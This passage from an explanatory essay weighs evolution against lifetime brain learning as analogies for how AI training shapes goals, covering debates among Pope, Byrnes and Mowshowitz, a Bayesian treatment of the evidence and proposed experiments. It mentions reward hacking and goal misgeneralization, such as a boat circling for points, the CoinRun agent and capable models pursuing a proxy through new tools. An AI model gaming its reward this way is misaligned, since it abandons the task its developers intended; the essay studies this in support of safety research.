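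### Learning within one lifetime

Pope and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, prefer to compare AI training with learning in one person's brain. In reply to a question from CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes wrote that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, which then runs within a lifetime. In this comparison, the brain's reward system corresponds to the training program, and the values a person acquires to the AI system's goals.

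| | Evolution analogy | Lifetime-learning analogy |
|---|---|---|
| What does the training | Natural selection | The brain's learning processes |
| What counts as doing well | Passing on genes | Reward signals and accurate predictions |
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | Connections in one brain |
| What comes out | Bodies, and brains that can learn | An adult's habits and values |

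The comparison with learning within a lifetime has clear advantages, because a brain, like a neural network, learns through many small changes to one system, and that same system then acts. Still, Pope writes that he doesn't find learning within a lifetime very informative, only more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

The two analogies suggest different sizes of mismatch. Few people want to spread their genes as widely as possible, but nearly everyone wants some of the things their brain has rewarded, such as good food and the company of friends. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope considers the hypothesis that reinforcement learning agents simply do what they are trained to do. He thinks this isn't quite true, but is closer to the truth than many AI safety researchers believe. If it were true, people would still not want genetic fitness, because their brains were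 never trained on it.

Someone who loves sugar wants what their reward system rewards, so their taste for junk food is a success of inner alignment. The mismatch is between the reward system and good nutrition, and natural selection created it by rewarding sweetness. The evolution analogy conflates the gap between the purpose and the reward with the gap between the reward and the goal. Developers face both gaps. They can narrow the first by testing and correcting the reward, which natural selection could do only very slowly, but they can easily miss a flaw, as the boat that circled for points shows.

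But a person's values don't simply match what their brain rewards. Some people refuse addictive drugs because they expect the drugs to change what they care about, just as Turner's robot leaves its reward button alone. Others become addicted and give up things they used to value. Children with similar upbringings grow up to want different things. The lifetime analogy therefore also supports the weak form of the conclusion. It gives less support to the strong form, because the goals it leads us to expect are usually connected to what earned reward.

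The analogy with the brain has its own weaknesses as a guide to AI. A brain's connections keep changing throughout life, unlike the weights of most released language models, and babies don't start with the knowledge that pretraining provides. Neither of Pope's two concrete examples of lessons from the brain is about goals. They are that effective learning doesn't require gradient descent and that it can require far less data than GPT-4 needed.

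Researchers also disagree about how much of human motivation is learned. Byrnes says he puts more weight on learning within a lifetime than Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby do, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to them. If genes specify human desires in detail, natural selection shaped those desires more directly than Pope allows, which makes the original comparison somewhat more convincing. But the comparison would still be with a process that never adjusts an individual brain's connections one by one.

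### What evolution adds to experiments

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether evolution is evidence at all. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that selecting agents by results generally gives them goals far from the criterion, and let $E$ be the fact that humans don't mainly want genetic fitness. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

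Suppose that $H$ has a 50 per cent prior probability and would make $E$ certain. If $E$ had a 5 per cent chance of being true without $H$, learning $E$ raises the probability of $H$ to about 95 per cent. But if brains that learn for themselves had a 90 per cent chance of producing $E$ even without $H$, the probability of $H$ rises only to about 53 per cent. Pope makes this argument about the sharp left turn and extends it to goals.

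Mowshowitz objects that if humans had turned out to consciously pursue genetic fitness, everyone would have become more optimistic about AI, so the fact that they don't must be some evidence too. He is right about the logic, and it fits Pope's position better than either of them suggests. In the second example, finding that humans did want genetic fitness would have refuted $H$ completely, but that outcome was unlikely from the start, so not observing it is only very weak evidence for $H$.

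The weak form no longer depends on evolution, because the CoinRun agent is an example from machine learning itself. The same experiments count against treating the strong form as a general law, because a small change to the training levels sometimes made the mismatch much smaller. In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia complains that she has been hearing the same analogy for fifteen years and would rather see results about machine learning. For most questions about present systems, researchers already have such results or could get them.

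Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about future systems, and the human example still has some appeal there because humans are the only known case of an agent produced by selection becoming intelligent enough to remake its surroundings and give itself options its ancestors never had. Mowshowitz similarly argues that success with today's models doesn't show that the same methods will work on much more capable ones. Pope expects most of these methods to carry over with ordinary engineering, but he thinks researchers should check. He suggests picking a safety method and a separate advance in capability at random, combining them, and measuring whether the safety method becomes less effective.

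A similar experiment could test the claim drawn from the human example. Researchers could train models of increasing ability with a limited set of tools, then give them new tools that let them satisfy a proxy without doing the task. If the strong form of the argument is right, the more capable models should pursue the proxy more often, even when the training reward was accurate. If they keep doing the task, the comparison with contraception would be much less convincing, at least for models trained this way.
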